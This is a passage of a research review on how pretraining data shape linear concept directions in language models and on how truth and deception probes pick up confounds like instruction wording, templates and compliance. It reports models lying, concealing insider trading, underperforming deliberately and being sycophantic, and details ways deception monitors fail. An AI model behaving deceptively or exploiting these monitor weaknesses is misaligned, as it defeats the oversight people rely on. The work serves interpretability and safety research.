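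Steering has a similar limit, which depends on strength. Adding αaᵢ to an activation has the same effect as raising concept i by α without changing any other concept's value. But later layers have to read those values from overlapping directions. Suppose a later layer reads concept j as ReLU(aⱼ·h − 0.3), j is absent, and the two directions overlap by 0.2. Steering with α = 1 adds 0.2 to the dot product, which the ReLU filters out. Steering with α = 3 adds 0.6, and the layer responds as if concept j were present. In this example, the side effect begins once α exceeds 1.5, so a vector that changes only its own concept at low strength can change others at higher strength.

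## What happens to a concept's direction when the pretraining data change

In toy networks, a concept that is rare in the training data gets a short direction, heavy interference or no direction. To test whether this also happens in language models, researchers have to either train them on different data or count what their training data contained, and then examine the activations.

Three properties of the data could affect a concept's direction. Frequency is how often the concept occurs, and variety is how many different contexts it occurs in. Independent variation means that each of two concepts sometimes occurs without the other, which is the separation condition applied to training data. A thousand copies of one racist slogan give toxicity high frequency but no variety. Insults from a hundred forums add variety, but if all of them use crude slang, toxicity still doesn't vary independently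 of crudeness.

### Adding toxic text to a clean corpus

Developers often remove toxic text from pretraining data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this makes toxicity harder to control later. They began with a toy transformer with four layers and four-dimensional activations. Its training data came from three cyclic chains, each of which ran through the same four symbols in a different order and produced four distinct sequences. They counted each sequence as a concept. With 12 concepts in four dimensions, the largest overlap between any two concepts' directions can't be below 0.43.

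In one experiment, one chain was made rarer than the others, and each concept's entanglement was measured as its largest absolute cosine similarity with any other concept. Rare concepts overlapped more than common ones. As the rare chain's share of the data grew, the entanglement of its concepts fell towards the average of the other concepts, about 0.8. It did not fall below that average, so the experiment gives no evidence that extra data can make a concept's direction cleaner than average. The directions were also probe weights, which can differ from the directions along which the concepts move activations.

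In the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised 4chan's share of the data from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice, from different random starts.

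They then fitted a linear probe to each of the 384 attention heads in each model, using 8,960 texts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated statements about 13 demographic groups that people had rated for toxicity. On average, the probes were more accurate in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the model trained on none (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points). The interval comes from comparing two models and apparently reflects variation among heads, so it doesn't show how much the average would vary between training runs.

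A gain of about one point is small, but the number of highly accurate heads, which steering uses, also rose. Of the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the best toxicity probe, about six were toxic for the clean model and 11 for the model trained with 4chan data.

### Steering compared at equal loss

To reduce toxicity, Li and colleagues used Inference-Time Intervention on 30 attention heads at three strengths. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan data, which had the lowest toxicity after steering. An automatic classifier scored the models' continuations of prompts from ToxiGen and from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to elicit toxic text. Scores run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more toxic text. The loss is measured on ordinary web text.

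| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

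At each steering strength, the model trained on 4chan data is less toxic than the clean model. But the same nominal strength also raises its loss more, by 0.61 compared with 0.28 for the clean model under strong steering.

Weak steering gives a fairer comparison because it raises both models' losses by 0.03. At that strength, the 4chan model is much less toxic than the clean model on ToxiGen (16.3 against 36.3) and somewhat less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (20.1 against 24.8). At a loss of 2.85, the 4chan model scores 8.2 on ToxiGen and 14.3 on RealToxicityPrompts, while interpolating between the clean model's medium and strong results gives about 21.4 and 14.7. The 4chan model therefore keeps its advantage on ToxiGen but has almost none on RealToxicityPrompts. The attention-head probes came from ToxiGen, and if the steering vectors did too, they may simply suit that dataset better.

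Without steering, toxicity rose as the share of 4chan in the pretraining data went from 0% to 20%. With steering, it fell until the share reached 10% and then rose again, though it stayed below the level of the model trained without 4chan. The models kept getting better at answering whether a text was toxic, so a model that recognises toxicity better isn't necessarily easier to steer away from it. Models trained on more 4chan also start out more toxic, which steering has to overcome. This may explain the reversal, but Li and colleagues didn't establish its cause.

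Pretraining on 4chan data also helped methods that use no steering vector. With a prompt asking for respectful output, the 4chan model had toxicity scores of 29.1 and 24.8 on the two benchmarks, compared with 32.1 and 31.0 for the clean model, with the same loss. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the 4chan model scored 13.0 on RealToxicityPrompts with a loss of 2.73, and the clean model scored 29.7 with a loss of 2.71. Supervised fine-tuning gained only about two points on either benchmark. The DPO result is good evidence that exposure to toxic text made toxicity easier to control, but it doesn't show that a cleaner direction is the reason.

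The evidence on adversarial attacks is weaker. Under strong steering, attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful prompts for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean one, a difference of 15 prompts. Strong steering had also damaged the 4chan model more than the clean one.

### What else changed along with toxicity

Because Li and colleagues kept the clean text fixed, removing clean text can't explain their results. But the model with the most 4chan data trained on 28% more tokens than the clean one, and longer training could improve many representations. They report a comparison at equal token counts only for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and not for probes or steering. MMLU accuracy was 31.2% with no 4chan data and 32.8% with 20% 4chan data.

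Posts on 4chan also differ from C4 in vocabulary, format and subject. The probes had to separate toxic from benign ToxiGen statements, so a direction for forum style wouldn't be enough to raise their accuracy, but knowledge of the subject might raise it. The posts came from a political board where users often target ethnic and sexual minorities, and the model may have learned more about the groups that ToxiGen covers. Adding the same amount of civil forum discussion about those groups would have tested this explanation.

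Frequency and variety also rose together, because adding more 4chan data meant adding new posts. Repeating a small set of posts until it made up 10% of the data would have changed frequency alone. Li and colleagues also didn't apply the toy experiment's measure of entanglement to the Olmo models. They infer that toxicity overlaps less with other concepts because probes work better and steering has fewer side effects.

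### How often a fact must occur before it becomes linear

Researchers can also leave the training data alone and count what is in them. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, did this for factual relations such as the one between a musician and an instrument. For each relation, they tried to replace most of the model's computation with one linear formula,

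o ≈ Ws + b,

where s is a middle-layer activation at the subject ("Miles Davis") and o is the final activation from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). W is an average, over eight examples, of the matrix that describes how small changes in s change o, multiplied by a scaling factor for each relation. To test the formula, they used it to edit the activation for "Miles Davis" so that the model should name another musician's instrument. The share of such edits that work is the relation's causality score.

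They searched about two trillion tokens of training data for some 10,000 subjects and objects and counted how often each pair appeared in the same training sequence. They made these counts for eight checkpoints of the OLMo family, which includes Olmo-1B. For GPT-J, an older open model, they used counts for the whole dataset.

The correlation between a relation's average number of co-occurrences and its causality score was 0.82. Counts of the subjects alone or the objects alone gave lower correlations, of 0.66 and 0.59, which suggests that the model has to see the two together and not merely become familiar with the words. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the average pair had occurred together about this often:

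| Model | Parameters | Co-occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 4,000 |

The stage of training made little difference. Relations that had appeared often enough to pass the threshold by 41 billion tokens usually had a good linear formula already, while rarer relations got one later or not at all. The smallest model needed the most examples. This would be expected if concepts compete for dimensions, but three models are too few to establish that.

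The relation between a star and its constellation is an exception. A star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average. Given a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, yet the causality score was only 44%. A model can therefore use rare knowledge without storing it in a form that one linear formula can capture. If rare forms of deception work the same way, a model could be good at them even though a linear probe detects them poorly.

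Merullo and colleagues also used this relationship in reverse, estimating how often an object appeared in the training data from the quality of a relation's linear formula. About 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten. An estimator fitted on OLMo achieved that accuracy for 65% of its estimates on GPT-J, compared with 42% for one that used only the models' probabilities and accuracy. This method could help outsiders guess what is in a model's undisclosed training data, but single estimates can be far off. For the pair Prince Harry and Princess Diana, the estimator put Diana's frequency at 131, when the true figure was 27,094.

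These thresholds are based on counts of name pairs, so they can't be applied to deception, which has no such pairs. A relation also needs a whole matrix, while a yes-or-no concept needs only one direction. The study is also correlational. Countries and their largest cities occur together more often than stars and constellations, but they also do so in many more kinds of text, so variety could explain part of the effect.

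### How a truth direction can arise

Text rarely labels its statements as true or false, so it isn't obvious why next-token prediction should produce a truth direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

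Their toy data consist of sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are many possible attributes, knowing which case applies improves the prediction of the second attribute by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1−ρ) log₂(1−ρ) bits.

This is one bit when half of the sequences are true, 0.08 bits when 99% are, and nothing when all of them are.

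A transformer with a single layer can compute truth from facts that it has memorised:

1. Attention averages the contributions of the subject and the attribute.
2. "France" contributes a prediction of "Paris" and subtracts a vector for "France". "Paris" contributes the vector for "France" and subtracts the prediction of "Paris". For a matching pair everything cancels. For "France" and "Rome" nothing does.
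3. The activation is therefore shorter after a true statement. The next operation, normalisation, rescales all activations to the same length, which enlarges whatever did not cancel.

Suppose every activation contains a fixed component of size 1, and the mismatch in a false statement leaves a perpendicular remainder of length 2, while a true statement leaves none. After normalisation, the fixed component is 1 for true statements and 1/√5, or about 0.45, for false ones, so a linear probe on that component separates them perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that in this construction no linear probe could do so before normalisation. The same rescaling also helps the model directly by making its next prediction more confident after a true statement than after a false one.

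When they trained all the parameters of such a model with ρ = 0.99, it memorised the facts within 1,000 batches. For a while it predicted the correct second attribute even after a false first one. A linear truth encoding appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, by which time the model had seen roughly a million sequences, about 10,000 of them false. The encoding appeared later when fewer sequences were false. It still appeared when only one in 1,000 was false, but not when all were true.

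A simpler version with fixed attention did develop the encoding from true sequences alone. This is probably because a model that can adjust its attention learns to ignore the first pair, which carries no useful information if every statement is true. The network's structure therefore affects how much contrast the data must contain.

Small transformers trained on simple English statements, one relation at a time, developed the encoding in the same two phases. Large models show some of the same behaviour. In Llama-3-8B, the correct answer was 4.55 times less likely when a statement followed two false sentences than when it followed two true ones. Steering with the difference of means between true and false statements tended to make the correct answer more likely again.

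Checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B show a slower and less distinct version of the two phases:

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of truth probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

In Pythia, however, Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalisation creates the separation, which builds up gradually over many layers. The explanation of why a truth direction is useful may therefore hold for large models even though the toy model's mechanism does not.

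Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weak. In 2,913 news articles, annotators had marked about 2% of events as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But in this annotation scheme, "false" means that the article presents the event as not having happened. If an article correctly reports that a summit was cancelled, the summit is marked as a false event even though the article is accurate.

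"Truth" in these experiments means agreement with the claims usually made in the training data, regardless of the speaker's intent, so a widespread misconception would count as true. If the same logic applies to deception, training would favor representing intent separately from falsehood only where intent helps the model predict the text, for instance because liars, unlike people who are mistaken, later try to avoid being found out.

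### Removing a subject from the data

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model performed near chance on medical exams. Yet linear probes on the filtered models could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as probes on unfiltered models, and the small remaining gap shrank as the models grew. This result seems to contradict the expectation that if exposure builds a concept's direction, filtering should weaken it.

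Their explanation is that the probe detects unfamiliarity. The filtered model has hardly trained on medical terms, so it can separate them from other tokens without any medical knowledge. But toxic text consists mostly of words that also occur in harmless text, so recognising it requires knowledge of how people combine them.

A further test supports this account. Rathi and Radford trained probes to distinguish text on neurology from text on infectious disease, and the probes did worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one. In a filtered model, a direction that separates medicine from everything else can be good enough to detect medical text, but it probably isn't specific to medicine and would also respond to any other subject the filter had removed.

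The filtering method also affected how easily the models could be controlled later. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained on data with medical tokens replaced by a placeholder refused held-out health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained on data with whole medical documents removed refused both kinds of request at similar rates. Filtering can therefore make refusal easier or harder to teach, depending on what remains around the missing content.

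Other work suggests that the type of content matters. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats and obtained models that resisted attempts to restore the knowledge. It suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities such as toxicity, which a model can exhibit without knowing anything in particular. This hypothesis is about behaviour, but it fits the probe results. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), which suppresses the influence of toxic tokens during training, describes its models as lacking toxic directions and counts this as an advantage, although it is a drawback for anyone who wants to monitor or steer toxicity afterwards.

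Some structure may survive filtering because it doesn't depend on particular texts. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) reports that the geometric arrangement of related words persisted after large changes to how often words occur together. The proposed explanation is that many other words reflect the same underlying variable and collectively produce the arrangement. By analogy, removing every text that mentions lying might leave much of the model's representation of lying in place, since stories about trust, secrets and betrayal would remain.

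### Labelling harmful text

Developers can also keep harmful material but rewrite or label it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. One model saw only safe text. The others also received examples of refusals and harmful web text that a language model had rewritten to explain the danger. They began receiving this data at the start of training or after 20% or 60% of it. In one set of experiments, the harmful text also contained a special marker at random positions.

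Linear probes separated safe from unsafe web text best in the models trained on this material from the start. The effect was slight without the marker and much larger with it, partly because of how the model computes token probabilities. The log-odds of the marker against any fixed token are a linear function of the last-layer embedding, so a model that learns to predict the marker in harmful text also learns a linear score for harmfulness. The researchers found a similar trend in the first and thirteenth layers, where this argument doesn't apply directly.

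The models with the clearest separation weren't the safest in ordinary use. Under standard sampling, the base models whose interventions began after 20% or 60% of training completed the fewest harmful requests, and the model trained only on safe text completed the most. Starting early worked best when the researchers used the marker for control, discarding partial answers that the model was likely to follow with the marker. This method uses the model's learned prediction of a word rather than adding a vector to its activations.

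In Li and colleagues' experiment, the clean model was the least toxic one before steering, so the poor result for safe-only training supports their work less than it seems to. They added 4chan posts, which are examples of toxicity, while Sam and colleagues added rewritten texts and refusals, which also teach a model how to respond to harmful requests. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that starting earlier also meant training on more of this material. They point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount, so timing seems to matter too, but their design doesn't separate timing from amount for the probe results.

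The labels also cover a wide range of content. They follow a scheme from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), in which a language model scores each text from 0 to 5 and gives a brief reason, such as "financial advice" or "terrorism". A probe trained on these scores may detect a collection of risky topics instead of a single concept of harm.

### Extracting a direction from the model's own training data

Training data can also affect how well a set of extraction data works, so a set that works well in one model may work poorly in a closely related one. *Genesis Steering* (2026) describes steering vectors built from examples that a model probably saw in training. In Tülu-3-8B, which had trained on most of the selected examples, these vectors steered better than vectors from random subsets of the same size. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had not, the same examples did worse than random ones. Both models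 started from the same pretrained Llama model, so the difference presumably comes from fine-tuning.

### Frequency, variety and independent variation

None of the five main studies isolates all three properties:

| Study | Frequency | Variety | Independent variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Changed, along with total data | Rose with frequency | Not tested; toxicity came with forum style |
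| Merullo and colleagues | Measured, not changed | Not measured | Not tested |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | Changed the share of false sequences | Not tested | Built into the toy data, with no confounded version for comparison |
| Rathi and Radford | Cut sharply for medicine | Fell with frequency | Not tested |
| Sam and colleagues | Changed, along with timing | Not tested | Not tested |

The evidence is strongest for frequency, though the reversal Li and colleagues found above 10% shows that higher frequency is not always better for steering. The evidence for variety is indirect, and these experiments provide almost no evidence on whether a language model needs independent variation to learn separate directions.

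A direct test would train two models on separate corpora with the same number of tokens and the same amount of toxic text. In the first corpus, all toxic text would be crude and all other text polite. In the second, half of the toxic text would be polite, and an equal amount of harmless text would be crude. Researchers would then use the same balanced extraction data on both models and check whether steering toxicity also changes crudeness. If the toy models are a good guide, a model short of dimensions should tend to merge the two concepts when trained on the first corpus, while training on the second should favor keeping them separate.

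## Truth and deception probes trained on different mixtures of data

Researchers can rarely retrain a large model to see how its data shaped a concept, but they can easily change the examples they use to fit a probe. Many groups have fitted linear probes for truth or deception, each on its own mixture of examples. In 2026, several studies ran such probes on shared tests, and the failures showed what else the probes had learned from their examples.

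### Four things a deception probe may detect

A "deception probe" may respond to falsehood, to disbelief (the model represents its own statement as false), to an intent to mislead, or to an instruction to lie. These can occur separately:

| Case | Falsehood | Disbelief | Intent to mislead | Instruction to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model repeats a misconception from its training data | Yes | No | No | No |
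| The model plays a flat-earther in a story | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A researcher tells the model to lie but inserts a true reply | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| The model hides a failure behind true but selective statements | No | No | Yes | No |

To label disbelief, researchers need to establish what a model believes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) take a model's beliefs to be the answers its default assistant gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They keep only the questions it answers correctly, so the statements it disbelieves are exactly the false ones. Under this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the earth is flat. They chose the definition for safety reasons, because users read the same false claim regardless of why the model makes it.

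### Why negated statements are needed

Early truth probes trained on affirmative statements failed on the same statements with "not" added. Marks and Tegmark put negated statements in their data, and in 2024 Lennart Bürger and others explained why this helps. They found that truth moves activations along two directions, one that works the same way for all statements and one that reverses under negation. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

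τt_G + τp t_P,

where t_G is the general direction and t_P the one that depends on polarity. For city statements, τp is 1 whenever the named city and country belong together, so t_P may largely encode that association.

A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements has the direction 2(t_G + t_P). When this probe scores a negated statement, the part of the score that depends on truth is 2τ(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²). If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements in the training data, t_P cancels and the probe's direction is 2t_G.

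The relative lengths of t_G and t_P depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured both in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and others had analysed, each explained about 33%, and in later layers t_G dominated. Consistent with this, a probe trained on affirmative city statements had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements in layers 4 to 10, although its AUROC on affirmative ones was nearly perfect. Its performance on negated statements recovered in the middle layers.

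Probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements transfer well to new topics. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on such statements about cities and tested them on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, where they reached accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99 in two sizes of LLaMA-2. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the wording scored 0.50 on the same transfer. Word patterns therefore can't explain the probes' accuracy, but falsehood and disbelief still vary together in these data.

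### Labels taken from the instruction

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and others (2025) used a probe to try to detect deliberate lying. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes their method. The researchers use each factual statement twice, once after an instruction to act as an honest person and once after an instruction to act as a deceptive one. They drop the last five tokens so that the probe can't use the statement's truth. The honest and deceptive examples therefore differ in the instruction and any intent it produces, but not in whether the statement is false.

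These probes reached AUROCs of 0.96–0.999 on tests of strategic deception, such as concealing insider trading, but they also flagged fiction and role-play. A control in *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows that the training task itself has little to do with lying. The researcher inserted replies that gave no answer, and so could not be lies, after honest and dishonest instructions, and probes still distinguished the two instructions.

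The same paper gives an exact version of the problem in a simple game, where a model knows a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal, so a probe fitted on these trials could be detecting either. On rival trials the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to exactly 1.

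In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to lie to every rival, a probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit at the last layer, while a probe fitted on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, and the prompt stated the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy. Still, the result shows that a probe can score below chance when the information is present in the activations.

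Natarajan and colleagues fitted 2,000 instruction-based probes to Gemma-2-9B and measured how much each design choice affected their AUROC:

| Choice | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Wording of the honest and dishonest prompts | 70.6% |
| Layer | 2.7% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% |

In Llama-3.3-70B, the prompts explained 71.0%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent rather than content. A simpler explanation is that only the prompts differ between the two classes. Both classes contain the same facts, so changing the facts can hardly move the direction. The shares also depend on how widely each factor varied, and the researchers tried only three layers.

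They also wrote prompts for 16 kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and partial truth. Over ten test datasets, the standard prompt averaged 0.689 and the best single prompt 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797. This selection accounts for part of the gain, but the best prompt on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, against 6% expected by chance. On artificial tests of each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only eight, so the probes also have much in common.

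In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allow it to omit or downplay damaging facts, but it answers a question about the 737 MAX truthfully. The standard probe flags this answer as deceptive, perhaps because the probe detects departures from the assigned role.

### Perfect transfer from a shared template

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) has a clear example of a confound. Nyoma collected honest answers and lies from Qwen2.5-1.5B about 12 facts each in geography, science and history. Probes trained on each subject detected lies in both of the others with an AUROC of 1.000, which looks like strong evidence for a general deception direction.

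However, every lie followed the same invitation to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. The fiction template, the instruction to lie and prompt length therefore all varied with lying, although topic did not. A probe that detected only the template would also score 1.000 in all six cases. Nyoma acknowledges this. The results by layer also suggest that the probes detected the template, because transfer from geography to science was at least 0.965 at every layer, whereas in Llama-3.1-8B a general truth direction became dominant only in the middle layers.

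Nyoma then added a bluffing game as a second way of eliciting lies. To compare models with different activation spaces, he described each activation by its cosine similarity to the activations of 48 neutral prompts. Probes trained on one format and tested on the other averaged 0.873 within a model and 0.821 between models, so the original template can't account for the whole signal. But in both formats the model is still told to say something false, so lying remains confounded with the instruction to lie. Prompt length also matters. After Nyoma padded the honest prompts to equal length, transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. He leaves unresolved whether the padding itself disturbed Phi-3.

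Steering the model by adding the direction while it answered simple questions produced no plausible lies in eight attempts. At high strength, the model wrote story-like text, with "Snowfall" in place of Everest. Nyoma concludes that deception is readable but not steerable in these models, though the output is also consistent with a direction that represents the fiction game.

### Ten datasets and the transfer between them

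Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared probes on ten datasets. Five cover different types of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical (valid and invalid inferences)
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical (a correct or incorrect verdict on a described action)

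For the first four, a language model wrote true claims and then negated them, for example by changing a number, substituting a wrong name or adding "not". The topics vary widely, but "not" is more common in the false claims, so polarity isn't fully independent of truth.

In the sycophancy dataset, the model first answers a science question on its own, then sees it again with a biography of an expert user who prefers a certain answer. In the lying examples, the user prefers a different answer from the model's and the model switches to it. In the honest examples, the user prefers the model's original answer and the model keeps it. The model therefore ends up agreeing with the user in every example, and biographies and questions are balanced between the lying and honest examples. But the user disagrees with the model's original answer only in the lying examples, so a probe could detect the user's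 apparent error instead of the model's lie.

The expectation-inverted dataset places true and false statements after an instruction to play a dishonest person. The researchers count a true statement as the lie here because it violates what the user expects. The other three datasets are existing tests of insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play.

They fitted logistic regressions to layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, averaging over the tokens of the reply:

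| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any dataset | The same dataset | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional | Empirical | 0.99 |
| Sycophancy | Definitional | 0.60 |
| The five truth types | Sycophancy, expectation-inverted | About 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted | The five truth types | About 0.28 |
| All datasets | Each dataset | About as good as the best individual probe |

The score of 0.28 is partly a result of how the expectation-inverted data is labeled. A probe that learned literal truth from that data would learn it with the sign reversed and score 0 on the five truth types. Flipping the sign of the probe that scored 0.28 raises its score to 0.72, so it carries some information about literal truth.

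The labels also prevent the joint direction from representing literal truth, because it has to score a true statement as honest after "Please tell me a fact" and as a lie after the instruction to be dishonest. A direction for doing what the prompt asks would give the required scores on those two kinds of data.

### What joint training establishes

Joint training shows that one direction can predict the labels in every domain, but not that the domains share a truth direction. Suppose truth moves activations along (1, 0, 0) in one domain, (0, 1, 0) in a second and (0, 0, 1) in a third, with nothing else varying. A probe with weights (1, 1, 1), the sum of these directions, would classify all three domains perfectly. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be such sums.

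The joint direction is also not unique. After fitting a probe to all the domains, Ying and colleagues removed its direction from the activations, fitted another, and repeated the process. The first five directions were mutually perpendicular, and all had high accuracy across the domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading.

After Ying and colleagues removed the directions shared by all or several domains, they still found directions that performed well in one domain and near chance in the others. In a separate test, they erased everything that linearly predicted one truth type and retrained the probes. Probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own data, but transfer failed for some domains and not for others. A model fitted to this pattern gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six domains. They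 conclude that truth directions form a spectrum from general to specific.

They also found that the geometry of two probes predicts how well one transfers to the other's data. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in transfer, while a version that takes account of the test data explained 98%:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B),

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. Activations vary mostly along fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions, and differences between probes along the others hardly affect the scores. For example, the weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) have an ordinary cosine of −0.98. If the first coordinate has variance 1 and the second 0.0001, cos_Σ is +0.98.

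The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B classifies its own domain almost perfectly, a probe whose scores correlate strongly with B's will also do well there, so the strong relationship is less surprising. The formula also can't be used to predict performance on an unknown kind of lie, because fitting w_B requires labelled examples of it.

To test whether the model uses these directions, Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along them on 1,024 factual questions. They measured the change in the log-odds of the correct answer against a wrong answer of the same type. Domain-specific directions raised the log-odds by 0.05 on average (about 5% in the odds), and the general direction lowered them by 0.07 (about 7%). The effects were largest on questions where the model already favoured the right answer, so steering reinforced correct answers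 more than it fixed wrong ones.

This is only weak evidence that specific directions usually steer better. The test was factual, like most of the domains the specific directions came from, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even worse than the general one. Still, the general direction is another example of one that works well as a probe but poorly for steering. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports a mismatch between detecting deception and controlling it.

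### The effect of post-training

Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant, changes how well these probes transfer. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth and tested them on sycophancy. The AUROC was 0.74 in the pretrained versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. The probe direction for sycophancy also became less similar to the directions for the other types.

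In two Qwen models, the probe directions diverged in this way only when the researchers used much stronger regularisation, which penalises large probe weights. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change may explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they didn't test whether it causes the sycophancy. A truth probe used to monitor a model needs to be tested again after post-training, even if it was validated before.

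### Personas that hold false beliefs

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, on models playing 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. They paired each character's false answer with the default assistant's true answer to the same question. In the first test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character prompt. In the second, both answers follow the character prompt, so the true answer is less likely and breaks character.

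Three further tests set truth directly against a possible confound:

- **Likelihood:** earlier turns of the conversation reward wrong answers, so that the model expects another one.
- **Persona belief:** the model plays someone who privately holds a false belief but is free to say either thing.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The right answer is "(13)" and the wrong one "[11]".

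The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. Values above 0.5 mean that the probe ranks true answers as more honest.

| Training data | Own prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, with negations | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after honest or untruthful instructions | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
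| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| "Did you lie?" after instructed answers | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies in the same context | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
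| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Statements as chat replies, plus forced wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. To the chat statements they added questions such as "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?", each preceded by an instruction to always answer "No". They inserted both "Yes" and "No" as answers and labelled the correct one honest. When a model states a fact on request, the true statement is also the compliant one. In the added questions, the true answer is disobedient and unlikely, so a probe that relied on compliance or likelihood would misclassify either the chat statements or the added questions.

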